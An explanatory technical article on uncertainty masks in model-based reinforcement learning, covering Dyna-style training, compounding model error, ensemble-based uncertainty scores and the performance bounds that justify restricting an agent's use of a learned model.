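# Uncertainty masks in model-based reinforcement learning: using a learned model only where it is certain

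## How an agent learns from a model, and how the model misleads it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. An agent that learns only from real trials often needs millions of them, which is expensive on a robot and slow even in a simulator. Model-based reinforcement learning reduces this number by having the agent learn a model of its surroundings and then practise inside it. But the model has errors, and the agent learns from those too. To limit the harm, an uncertainty mask estimates how reliable the model is at each point of this imagined experience and keeps the unreliable parts out of the agent's training.

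### States, rewards and the value of an action

At each time step the agent observes the state *s* of its environment (for a simulated walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints). It chooses an action *a*, such as a set of torques on those joints, and receives a number, the reward *r*, along with the next state *s'*. These four items make up one transition. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, π, usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up all future rewards and counts later ones for less:

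$$\eta[\pi] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots\,\right]$$

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over the ways a run under the policy can turn out. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

Many agents also learn a value function, or critic, *Q(s,a)*, which estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. The critic learns from the condition that *Q(s,a)* should equal *r* + γ*Q(s',a')*, where *a'* is the policy's action in the next state. Each update needs only a single transition and works the same way wherever that transition came from. A model-free method uses only real transitions. A learned model is a network trained on real experience to predict the next state, and often the reward,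 from a state and an action. It can supply more transitions without further interaction with the real system.

### The Dyna loop

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sort model-based methods into four families. The first plans ahead in the model without learning a policy, the second sends gradients through the model, and the third uses the model to improve the critic's targets. The fourth uses the model to generate training data for a model-free agent. These methods are called Dyna-style, after an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed around 1990, and the masking methods grew out of them.

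1. The agent acts in the real environment with its current policy.
2. It stores every transition in the real buffer.
3. At intervals it retrains the model on the contents of that buffer.
4. It draws states from the real buffer and, starting from each, runs the policy inside the model for a few steps. Such an imagined sequence is a rollout, and its transitions go into a second store, the model buffer.
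5. It updates the critic and the policy on transitions from both buffers, many times per real step, and returns to the first step.

Most later work starts from Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), the version of this loop named in *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019). Its agent is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm. MBPO retrains its model every 1,000 real steps. For each real step it starts 400 rollouts and makes between 20 and 40 policy updates, more than model-free training usually tolerates. The published pseudocode updates the policy only on data from the model buffer. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) notes that in practice the algorithm mixes in real transitions. Imagined transitions still make up most of the critic's batches.

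On Ant, a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, MBPO scored as high after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. The extra updates alone do not explain this. When Janner and colleagues gave SAC a similarly high number of updates without a model on Hopper, a one-legged robot, it learned only marginally faster.

A learned model contains no information beyond the real data it was trained on, but it can still help the agent learn. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. First, value learning becomes unstable when an agent reuses a small set of real transitions too often, and fresh imagined transitions let it make more updates before that happens. Second, imagined rollouts follow the current policy, whereas the buffer of real data contains many transitions from older, worse policies.

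### Why the rollouts are short

MBPO starts each rollout at a state the agent really visited, anywhere in an episode, and runs it for *k* steps. Sutton's original scheme is the special case *k* = 1. The agent can practise the late part of a task without the model predicting all the earlier steps, and the critic estimates the rewards after those *k* steps. If the agent instead imagined whole episodes from the beginning, the model would have to predict 1,000 steps ahead on the benchmark tasks, and several earlier methods had to shorten the tasks for this reason.

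A small example shows what goes wrong in long rollouts. A system's state is a single number that grows by 10% at every step if left alone, so *s'* = 1.1*s*. The learned model is slightly wrong and predicts 15% growth, so *s'* = 1.15*s*. Both start at *s* = 1.

| Step | Real state | Model's state | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.52 | 0.19 |
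| 5 | 1.61 | 2.01 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 2.66 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 4.05 | 1.45 |

The tenth prediction is 29 times as far off as the first, although the model's rule is the same throughout. This happens because of compounding error: each prediction after the first starts from a state that is already wrong, multiplies that error by 1.15 and adds a new one. If the model had started each time from the real state, as it does in a one-step branched rollout, its tenth prediction would have been off by only 0.12.

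More generally, suppose the one-step error is at most ε, and one step of the model multiplies the distance between any two states by at most *L* (its Lipschitz constant). The error after *H* steps is then at most ε(1 + *L* + … + *L*^(*H*−1)). When *L* is above 1, this bound grows like ε*L*^*H*/(*L*−1), the rate given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the example, ε is 0.12 and *L* is 1.15, so the bound at ten steps is 2.4, while the actual error is 1.45.

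The error does not always explode, however. If the real system is *s'* = 0.5*s* + 1 and the model has 0.55 in place of 0.5, the error again starts at 0.05 but levels off near 0.22, because each sequence settles towards a resting point. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found this pattern with trained networks. In linear systems whose stability they could set, the prediction error soon levelled off if the system was stable and diverged too fast to plot if it was unstable. Across their experiments, the dynamics of the system mattered more than any choice about the network. A rollout length that is safe for one robot may therefore be too long for another, or for the same robot once it starts to fall over.

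Janner and colleagues tested different rollout lengths on Hopper. Their model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies did worse when trained on these than on shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. The best results came from lengthening the rollouts during training, on a schedule that needs tuning for each task.

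### Model exploitation

Compounding error makes imagined data wrong. Model exploitation is what follows when an agent then searches that data for the highest reward.

Suppose the reward in the example equals the state at every step, with no discounting, and the agent chooses between two policies. One lets the system grow, and the other earns a steady 2 per step, or 20 over ten steps. The steady policy is better because growth actually earns 17.5, but the model predicts that growth will earn 23.3. An agent trained in the model therefore chooses growth and earns 17.5 instead of the 23.3 it expected.

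If the model instead errs in the other direction and predicts growth of 5%, it values the growth policy at 13.2. The agent takes the steady 20 and loses no reward, though the same error could lose reward if growth were really the better choice. Searching for reward in the model therefore draws the agent toward policies whose value the model overestimates and away from those it underestimates. In a Dyna loop, the agent will eventually collect real transitions where the model's predictions were too high, and retraining will correct them, but the agent will have used real steps to find the error.

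Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, described the effect in deep networks. They argued that ordinary safeguards against overfitting do not cure it, because those safeguards improve predictions on states like the ones in the training data, while policy optimisation steers the agent to states where data are lacking. When they trained a policy on one model for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell. Training against several models at once improved performance, with further gains as they went from 5 models to 10 and 20.

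Short rollouts also help, by keeping the model close to states in the real buffer, where its one-step predictions are usually better. On Hopper, Janner and colleagues found that MBPO's return in the model was highly correlated with its return in the real environment, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. That is fair evidence that exploitation need not be severe. But short rollouts do not cancel a model's bias, because the critic itself chains one-step predictions together. In the example, a critic that is linear in the state and learns only from one-step model transitions still values growth at 23.3.

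Pan, He and colleagues (2020), in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident*, compared scores after 25,000 real steps on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and on three noisier versions of it. MBPO's scores dropped rapidly as the noise increased. Using a fixed or scheduled rollout length assumes that the model is about equally good everywhere at a given moment of training, and Frauenknecht and colleagues (2024) objected to this assumption. A long rollout is harmless where it stays in well-explored territory, but a rollout from a different starting state may leave that territory within two steps.

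Some failures don't depend on rollout length. In earlier work, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had found MBPO no better than an untrained policy on seven of fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a second set of MuJoCo benchmarks. They then reproduced the failure with one-step rollouts, where errors cannot compound along the rollout. One cause they identified was that the same network predicted both rewards and state changes, which had very different scales, so it learned the rewards badly and predicted them to be near zero. Methods that filter data by uncertainty had the same fault.

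### Two kinds of uncertainty

To use a model only where it is accurate, the agent needs a way to tell where it is inaccurate. The obvious candidate is the spread of the model's predictions, but a wide spread can have two causes, and only one of them is a reason to distrust the model.

Suppose a random gust shifts the one-number system by up to 0.1 at every step. No amount of data will predict the next gust, because the randomness is in the environment itself. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose also that the agent has seen only a handful of transitions, and that growth of 10% and growth of 15% fit them about equally well. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data, and a few hundred more transitions would show which rate is right. A model that accurately reproduces how the gusts vary is a good model, and a mask that rejected every noisy transition would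 discard good data and teach the agent that the environment is less random than it is.

A probabilistic ensemble represents both kinds of uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) set out the method, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) made it a standard tool for learned dynamics. Each network in the ensemble outputs a bell curve over the next state, with a mean μ and a variance σ². It is trained to give high probability to the next states that occurred, so it learns a wider curve where outcomes scatter more, and that width captures the aleatoric uncertainty.

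Several networks then learn the same task from different random starting weights. Where data are plentiful they all have to fit the same points and so end up close together. Where there are none, each extrapolates in its own way, and their disagreement captures the epistemic part. For one state dimension and *E* networks, with μ̄ the average of their means, the total variance splits exactly:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\sigma_e^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

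Suppose three networks have learned from states between 0 and 3. At *s* = 1 they predict 1.08, 1.10 and 1.12, each with variance 0.01. The epistemic part is about 0.0003, so nearly all the uncertainty is noise. At *s* = 50 they predict 40, 55 and 70, and the epistemic part is 150.

A single network's own variance is not a reliable warning because, as Chua and colleagues point out, it takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. The ensemble can be small; Chua and colleagues used five networks, and MBPO uses seven. Both train each network on its own random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling hurt performance, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, so they relied on random starting weights and shuffling instead.

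Disagreement between the networks is only indirect evidence of error. If the real system curves upwards beyond *s* = 3 and every network can represent only straight lines, the networks may agree closely and all be wrong. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the networks have enough capacity to represent the environment.

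MBPO also uses the ensemble to generate rollouts, picking one network at random for each imagined step. This makes it harder for a policy to exploit the errors of any one network, but it adds the networks' disagreement to the rollout as extra noise. In 2025, Frauenknecht and colleagues showed on a toy system that these rollouts soon spread much more widely than real ones.

### The mask

Pan and colleagues write the mask as a function *M(s,a)* that equals 1 where the agent may use the model's prediction and 0 where it may not. In ordinary model-based training, *M* is 1 everywhere. If *M* is 0 everywhere, the agent is model-free. A useful mask is 1 for some state-action pairs and 0 for others, and designing one involves four decisions.

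A masking method needs an uncertainty score for each state-action pair, which estimates how wrong the model may be there. Most methods compute it from the ensemble's disagreement. A rule then turns the scores into zeros and ones. It may keep the most certain fraction of each batch of imagined transitions, or accept every transition whose score falls below a fixed threshold. The designer must also decide whether a rollout continues past a rejected transition or ends there. Some methods give uncertain transitions a smaller weight or deduct from their reward instead of using a mask.

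The last choice concerns how the trusted region grows. This region is the set of states and actions where the score is low enough for the agent to use the model. Under a fixed threshold, it grows automatically as the agent collects real data, because the networks' predictions agree over a wider area and more imagined transitions score below the threshold. A rule that keeps a fixed fraction of each batch has no such growth built in. It admits the same share in the first epoch, when most of the batch may be bad, as in the last, when most of it may be good.

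## Why restricting the model can protect the policy: the performance bounds

A mask discards data that the agent could have trained on, so a designer needs some reason to expect a better policy from what remains. The usual reason is a performance bound, an inequality of the form

$$\text{real value} \;\ge\; \text{value in the model} - \text{gap}$$

The gap between a policy's value in the model and its real value grows with the model's error and with the number of steps for which the agent relies on the model, and a mask can reduce both. If a new policy's value in the model exceeds the old policy's real value by more than this gap, the new policy is also better in reality.

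### The error of a single prediction

These bounds measure error by total variation distance. For a given state and action, let *p* be the real distribution over next states and *p̃* the model's. The distance is half the summed difference between the two sets of probabilities (an integral, if states are continuous):

$$D_{TV}(p,\tilde p) = \tfrac12 \sum_{s'} \left|\,p(s'|s,a) - \tilde p(s'|s,a)\,\right|$$

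The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. At a distance of 0.2, one can pair up draws from the two so that 80% of the pairs match exactly.

In the one-number system at *s* = 1, with gusts that add normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, the real next state averages 1.10 and the model's prediction averages 1.15. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.20. If the prediction averaged 1.1125 instead, the distance would be about 0.05.

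### The bound for masked rollouts

Janner and colleagues had already proved a bound of this kind for MBPO. Their gap includes the model's error on data from the previous policy and a term that grows as the new policy moves away from the previous one. Taken literally, the gap is smallest when rollouts have length zero, meaning the agent never uses the model. They could justify short rollouts only after measuring the error of trained models on nearby policies and putting it into the formula.

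Pan and colleagues objected to the penalty for moving away from the old policy, because an agent with an almost perfect model should be free to search among all policies. They therefore based their bound on the model's error at the state-action pairs that the new policy visits inside the model. This error cannot be measured from real data, and it can be very large in long rollouts. They use the mask to address this problem.

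The proof uses a hybrid rollout, which nobody runs in practice. The rollout follows the learned model until the mask first rejects a state-action pair, at some random step *H*, then switches to the real environment and stays there. *Q̃*_mask(*s,a*) is the expected return of this rollout, and the proof compares it with the real value *Q*(*s,a*) in four steps.

1. Rewards lie between −*r*_max and *r*_max. If the pairs that the hybrid visits at some step are at distance *d* from those that the policy would visit in reality, the two average rewards differ by at most 2*r*_max·*d*. The extreme case moves a share *d* of the probability from the worst reward to the best.
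2. Both processes start from the same pair, so *d* is 0 at the start. Each further step adds at most the model's average error at that step.
3. An error at step *t* can shift every later reward. Discounted and summed, those shifts cost at most 2*r*_max·γ^(*t*+1)/(1−γ) times the error. The published formula has γ^*t* in place of γ^(*t*+1), which makes it slightly looser.
4. The hybrid still uses the model at step *t* with probability *w(t)*. When it does, the error is at most ε, the largest distance at any pair that the mask accepts. The average error at step *t* is therefore at most ε*w(t)*.

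Adding up over all steps gives the theorem:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \;\ge\; \tilde Q^\pi_{\text{mask}}(s,a) - \alpha\,\epsilon \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, w(t), \qquad \alpha = \frac{2 r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

With *r*_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, α is 200. Returns lie between −100 and 100, so no two values can differ by more than 200. Suppose the agent uses the model for ten steps, either without a mask or with one that passes half the pairs at every step, so that *w(t)* = 0.5^(*t*+1).

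| Use of the model | ε | Σγ^*t* *w(t)* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, no mask | 0.20 | 9.56 | 382 |
| Ten steps, no mask | 0.05 | 9.56 | 95.6 |
| Mask passes half | 0.20 | 0.99 | 39.6 |
| Mask passes half | 0.05 | 0.99 | 9.9 |

A gap of 382 is larger than any difference that could occur, so in the first case the bound gives no information. In the last case the real value is at most 9.9 below the value in the hybrid, which is a useful guarantee. The two middle rows each change one factor. Making the model four times as accurate divides the gap by four, while passing only half the pairs divides it by almost ten. Most of the protection in this example comes from using the model less, and would remain even if the mask chose its pairs badly.

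(The 9.9 is an average over starting pairs, half of which the mask rejects at once. From a pair that it accepts, the gap is 19.8.)

The bound also limits how much value the agent can lose by choosing its policy in the hybrid. Suppose every policy's value in the hybrid is within 9.9 of its true value, and the agent picks the policy with the highest value in the hybrid. The hybrid may understate the value of the truly best policy by up to 9.9 and overstate the value of the chosen one by up to 9.9, so the chosen policy's true value is at most 19.8 below the best.

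### How much of the 382 is real

Part of that figure comes from the proof adding up the errors of each step. Ten steps with an error of ε = 0.2 sum to a distance of 2, but a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. Lobel and Parr (2024) corrected this for the simulation lemma, the older result on which such bounds rest, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They track the overlap between the two distributions, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1−ε of it. After ten steps the overlap is at least 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, so the distance is at most 0.89.

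With this accounting, the unmasked gap falls from 382 to about 172, and the masked gap from 9.9 to about 9.3. The difference between them is smaller than under the original formula, but a gap of 172 on a scale of 200 still guarantees almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr prove a bound on a model's value error that cannot be tightened when the agent uses the model over an infinite horizon. Their example has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and one that gives no reward. The model wrongly predicts a small chance ε of moving from the first state to the second, and the error in its value estimate then equals their bound. At γ = 0.99, keeping that error within a tenth of the possible range requires ε below about 0.0011. A learned model is unlikely to be that accurate everywhere, which leaves the option of using it in fewer places and for fewer steps.

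### The bound inside a trusted region

In 2024 Frauenknecht and colleagues proved a bound that is closer to what a Dyna-style agent does, because it covers short rollouts that branch off from real states. Their trusted region 𝓔 is a set of states. Δ is the largest distance between model and reality at any state in 𝓔, for any action that the policy might choose there. The policy runs from the same start state in the real environment and in the model, and the count of rewards stops at step *T*, just before either run leaves 𝓔. Their Theorem 4.1 is then

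$$\eta[\pi] \;\ge\; \tilde\eta[\pi] - 2 r_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\,(t+1)\,\Delta$$

where η is the expected return up to *T* in the real environment and η̃ the same in the model. The proof uses the first two steps of the derivation above. The factor (*t*+1) reflects compounding error: the distances add up even though every prediction inside the region is nearly right. With Δ = 0.05, the real and imagined states may be half a unit of total variation apart by the tenth step, although the rollout has never left trusted ground.

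| Rewards counted | Gap at Δ = 0.05 | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 19.1 |
| 20 | 18.5 | 36.4 |
| 50 | 92.5 | 79.0 |

Doubling the rollout length from 10 to 20 steps multiplies the gap by 3.6, and by 50 steps the bound no longer guarantees anything. The region limits the size of each error but not the number of errors. A policy that keeps a robot in a familiar gait might never leave the region, and its rollouts would have no natural end, so the method needs a maximum rollout length as well as a threshold. Instead of a maximum length, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2025) add up the estimated error along the rollout and stop when the total passes a second limit.

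For ten steps at an error of 0.05, the penalty is 95.6 in Pan and colleagues' formula and only 5.2 in Theorem 4.1. The first counts each error's effect on all later rewards, whereas Theorem 4.1 leaves out the rewards after the exit, so its proof is not eighteen times sharper. At γ = 0.99, the rewards after the tenth step carry 90% of the total weight. The critic has to estimate them, and the theorem has no term for the critic's mistakes.

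### Where the algorithms depart from the theorems

Both theorems depend on the largest true error among the accepted pairs, which nobody can compute without knowing the real dynamics. The algorithms use an uncertainty score instead. Pan and colleagues require only that the score rise with the true error, because their method ranks transitions and never needs the error's size. Such a score can remove many bad transitions, but it does not limit the largest error among the accepted pairs. A single accepted pair on which all the networks agree but are wrong can set ε for the whole mask.

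*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) compared the region that its score marked as certain with the region where the model's predictions were accurate, using CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. The certain region lay inside the accurate region in every iteration checked. This is good evidence for a small system, with four state variables and a one-dimensional action. The conditions were also favourable, since the model had started from 30,000 real transitions with deliberately varied actions.

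Total variation is an awkward measure for the usual benchmarks. If the dynamics are deterministic, the real next state is a single point, and a network that outputs a bell curve is at distance 1 from it, however close its prediction. Pan and colleagues ran their main comparisons on deterministic MuJoCo tasks. With ε = 1, the mask that passes half the pairs has a gap of 198 out of 200, so the theorem cannot explain the gains they measured there. Their choice of α reflects the same difficulty. The proof in effect subtracts αε from the reward of every model step, which is 10 per step in the masked example, where no reward exceeds 1. In their experiments, they set α to 0.001 instead of 200 and multiplied it by a score on a different scale.

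The paper's NeurIPS *Meta Review* (2020) mentions the reviewers' concern about "a wide theory/implementation gap". One reviewer asked why noisier tasks had not needed stricter masks, as the analysis seemed to imply. The theorem does not quite imply this, because for a fixed error in the average prediction, more noise brings the predicted and true distributions closer together. If the gusts had a standard deviation of 0.4, the model that predicts 1.15 would be at a distance of 0.05 instead of 0.20. Noise requires a stricter mask only to the extent that it makes the model harder to learn.

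A more serious departure from the theorem comes after the mask rejects a state-action pair. In the theorem, the hybrid then continues in the real environment under the current policy. A real agent cannot do that, because it would have to place its robot in a state that the model generated. Instead, it estimates the remaining return with its critic, which it trains partly on stored real transitions from older policies. The age of these transitions does little harm in itself, since each one is a true sample of the dynamics and the critic's update uses the current policy's next action. But the mask stops the model where real data are scarce, so the critic also has the fewest real transitions to learn from there. Its estimate is therefore likely to be worst where the theorem assumes an exact value.

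The exit time in Theorem 4.1 raises a similar problem. Frauenknecht and colleagues can observe when the model's rollout leaves the trusted region, but not when the real system would have left it. They use only the model's exit and assume that the two trajectories stay close. The theorem supports that assumption for a few steps in a region where the model is accurate. The assumption fails if the real system would have left the region while the model's rollout stays inside it.

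### The cost that the bounds leave out

If a mask rejects every pair, *w(t)* is zero at every step and the gap disappears, but the agent also loses the data efficiency that was the reason for learning a model. Janner and colleagues' original bound was also tightest when the model was not used at all. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that too strict a mask leaves the agent hardly able to learn, but their inequality does not include that loss, because it only compares two values of the same policy. It does not describe how many real steps the agent needs to find a good policy, so a designer cannot use it to decide how strict the mask should be.

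Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, do include a price for the restriction, in the offline setting, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot collect more. They divide state-action pairs into known and unknown, and in their modified model any unknown pair leads to a state that pays the lowest reward for ever. Their bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one contains the term

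$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\,T_U}\right]$$

where *R*_max is the largest reward and *T_U* is the step at which the best policy, run in the real environment, first reaches an unknown pair. With *R*_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the term is 181 if that happens after 10 steps and 1.3 if it happens after 500. Restriction is cheap when the best behaviour stays on known ground, and may cost almost everything when it does not.

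That loss does not carry over directly to an agent that keeps collecting data, because such an agent can still learn from real transitions in the places its mask rejects, though more slowly, and can eventually make those places known. The gap between real and imagined value also has a second form, which *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) applies to learning from an expert's demonstrations. This form depends on the model's error at the state-action pairs the policy visits in the real environment. Masking does not reduce that error, because it only changes which predictions the agent uses. Reducing it takes real data from those pairs.

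## Measuring where the model lacks knowledge

An uncertainty score is a proxy for the model's true error, which the agent cannot compute. Most scores combine the means and variances that an ensemble's *E* networks predict for a state-action pair into one number. The common scores sometimes flag different transitions as unreliable, and they all miss errors that the networks share.

### Three scores for a Gaussian ensemble

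The simplest score is the variance of the members' means, which is the epistemic part of the ensemble's total variance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a form that adds up all the dimensions of the state:

$$u_{\text{MV}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\lVert \mu_e-\bar\mu\rVert^2$$

It ignores the variances that the members predict.

Pan and colleagues use a one-versus-rest score. It compares the bell curve of the member *k* that the agent drew to generate the next state with a single bell curve that summarises all the others. In one dimension, the summary has

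$$\mu_{-k}=\frac{1}{E-1}\sum_{e\neq k}\mu_e,\qquad \sigma_{-k}^2=\frac{1}{E-1}\sum_{e\neq k}\left(\sigma_e^2+\mu_e^2\right)-\mu_{-k}^2$$

so its width covers both the noise that the other members predict and the spread of their means. The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as the second distribution gives less probability to what the first one produces:

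$$u_k(s,a)=\ln\frac{\sigma_{-k}}{\sigma_k}+\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu_{-k})^2}{2\sigma_{-k}^2}-\frac12$$

In 2024 Frauenknecht and colleagues proposed comparing every member with every other. For each pair *e* and *f* they construct an intermediate bell curve:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{ef}^2}=\frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_e^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_f^2}\right),\qquad \mu_{ef}=\frac{\sigma_{ef}^2}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}+\frac{\mu_f}{\sigma_f^2}\right)$$

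The geometric Jensen-Shannon (GJS) divergence of the pair is the average of the two members' KL divergences from this curve, and the score is the average over all pairs:

$$u_{\text{GJS}}(s,a)=\frac{2}{E(E-1)}\sum_{e}\sum_{f<e}\frac12\Big[D_{KL}(\mathcal N_e\|\mathcal N_{ef})+D_{KL}(\mathcal N_f\|\mathcal N_{ef})\Big]$$

Suppose three members predict means of 0, 0 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.1. If the agent draws the member that predicts 1, the summary of the other two has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The drawn mean is ten standard deviations away, so the one-versus-rest score is 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50. If the agent draws a member that predicts 0, the other two predict 0 and 1, and their summary has mean 0.5 and variance 0.26. This is wide enough to cover the drawn member, so the score is only 1.6. The pairwise score is 8.3 whichever member the agent draws, because it averages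 0 for the pair that agrees and 1/(8 × 0.01) = 12.5 for each of the other two pairs.

| Score | Standard deviation 0.1 | Standard deviation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of means | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| One-versus-rest, drawn member predicts 0 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| One-versus-rest, drawn member predicts 1 | 50 | 3.1 |
| Pairwise GJS | 8.3 | 0.52 |

One-versus-rest therefore rates a transition, by whether the member that generated it disagrees with the others, while the pairwise score rates the state-action pair. The mask *M(s,a)* in Pan and colleagues' theorem is a function of the pair, but under their score the same pair can pass on one draw and fail on the next. This can help, because if the two agreeing members are right, the transitions they generate are worth keeping. But the agent cannot know that the majority is right, and where data are scarce, two networks may agree by chance.

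The right-hand column shows a second difference: the pairwise score measures disagreement relative to the noise, as total variation does, while the variance of the means does not. When all members predict the same variance σ², the pairwise score equals *E*/(4(*E*−1)) times the variance of the means divided by σ². However, this makes the score depend on the learned variance. In a nearly deterministic environment, where that variance shrinks towards zero, a tiny disagreement can produce a very large score.

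Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had earlier measured disagreement by each member's KL divergence from the ensemble's mixture, the average of the members' bell curves. This divergence has no closed form, so an agent would have to estimate it by sampling for every imagined transition. It also cannot exceed ln *E* for any member. In the example, the three divergences add up to 1.9 whether the third member predicts 1 or 100.

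The three closed-form scores take little computation once the networks have made their predictions. With seven networks, the pairwise score needs 21 comparisons, which is a few thousand operations for a robot with 17 state dimensions. One pass through a network with four layers of 200 units takes over 100,000 multiplications. Most of the computation therefore goes into running the ensemble, because every score needs a prediction from every member, while an unmasked rollout needs only one member per step.

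### Testing the scores

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked the two divergence scores on a simulated pendulum whose real dynamics they knew. A controller steered the pendulum towards upright ten times from the same starting angle, for 170 steps of 0.01 seconds each, and they trained an ensemble on the resulting 1,700 transitions. At each point on a grid covering all angles and speeds, they took the action the controller would choose and computed an upper bound on the total variation distance between the members' predictions and the real next-state distribution. They then mapped the two scores over the same grid to see how well each followed this error.

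The pairwise score gave a smooth map that was low where the model was accurate. One-versus-rest gave a much noisier map, and thresholding it produced a region without clear edges that did not match the region where the model was accurate. The one-versus-rest score was also low around the upright, motionless position, where the model's error was high. The model may have been poor there because, with the controller's settings, a swing still has about 43% of its starting amplitude after 1.7 seconds, so the training data circle this position without reaching it.

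The three-member example explains both faults. Each grid point has its own random draw of a member, so the score can jump thirtyfold between neighbouring points where the predictions hardly differ. And when one member disagrees with the rest, most draws pick a member of the majority, whose score is low because the outlier has widened the summary curve. If six of seven members predict 0 and one predicts 1, six out of seven draws give a score of about 1.

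This test checked how well the score matched the true error at each point, which is what a mask depends on. But it compared maps by eye, for one ensemble on a system with two state variables, and did not train an agent.

Pan and colleagues had earlier used a different test, training agents on a HalfCheetah with strong random disturbances to its actions and varying only the score. One-versus-rest gave higher returns than one-versus-all and negative likelihood. One-versus-all compares the drawn member with a summary of the whole ensemble, including that member. Negative likelihood measures how improbable the sampled next state is under the ensemble's prediction.

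Both alternatives have weaknesses. In the three-member example, one-versus-all gives 1.3 for a member that predicts 0 and 2.1 for the one that predicts 1, so the outlier barely stands out. Negative likelihood gives a bad score to rare but genuine disturbances, which is a particular problem in noisy environments. Pan and colleagues did not test the pairwise score, which came four years later, so their result is compatible with the pendulum test, because one-versus-rest may be better than these two and worse than GJS. Changing the score also changed the penalty that their method deducts from imagined reward, so the returns depend on more than how well the score works as a filter.

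Frauenknecht and colleagues also compared the returns from different scores on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot. In their own method, which stops a rollout when the score passes a threshold, one-versus-rest did well up to a return of about 7,000, and then training diverged. The variance of the means and the total ensemble variance both worked but gave lower returns than GJS. When they used GJS in Pan and colleagues' method, which ranks transitions, the agent learned only slightly faster and varied less between runs. The choice of score mattered much more for the threshold than for the ranking. One reason may be that they derive the threshold from a high percentile of the scores, so a few very large one-versus-rest scores can raise it enough to let bad transitions through.

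They argue that the two variances did worse because the total variance includes noise and the variance of the means leaves it out. That explanation is not fully convincing for Humanoid, because its standard dynamics are deterministic. The scale of the state variables may matter as much. A robot's joint speeds can be far larger than its joint angles, so they dominate a plain sum of variances, whereas GJS measures each dimension relative to its own predicted spread. Each team found its own score best, and only the pendulum test compared the scores with the model's error.

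### Errors that all members share

Networks that can represent only straight lines may agree and all be wrong, even where data are plentiful. Suppose the real next state is *s*², for *s* between 0 and 1. With evenly spread data, every member learns the line *s* − 1/6. At *s* = 1 they all predict 0.83, but the correct value is 1. The variance of the means, the one-versus-rest score and the pairwise score are all close to zero, and more data would not correct the predictions.

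Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, call this source of error model inadequacy. They separate it from parameter uncertainty, the part that comes from a lack of data and that disagreement does detect. Their proposed remedy is the learned variance, the σ² that each network already outputs. A network that predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for a target *y* minimises

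$$\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\ln\sigma^2$$

For a fixed squared error, this loss is smallest when σ² equals that error. A network that cannot fit part of the curve can therefore reduce its loss by predicting a large variance there, just as it would where the data are noisy.

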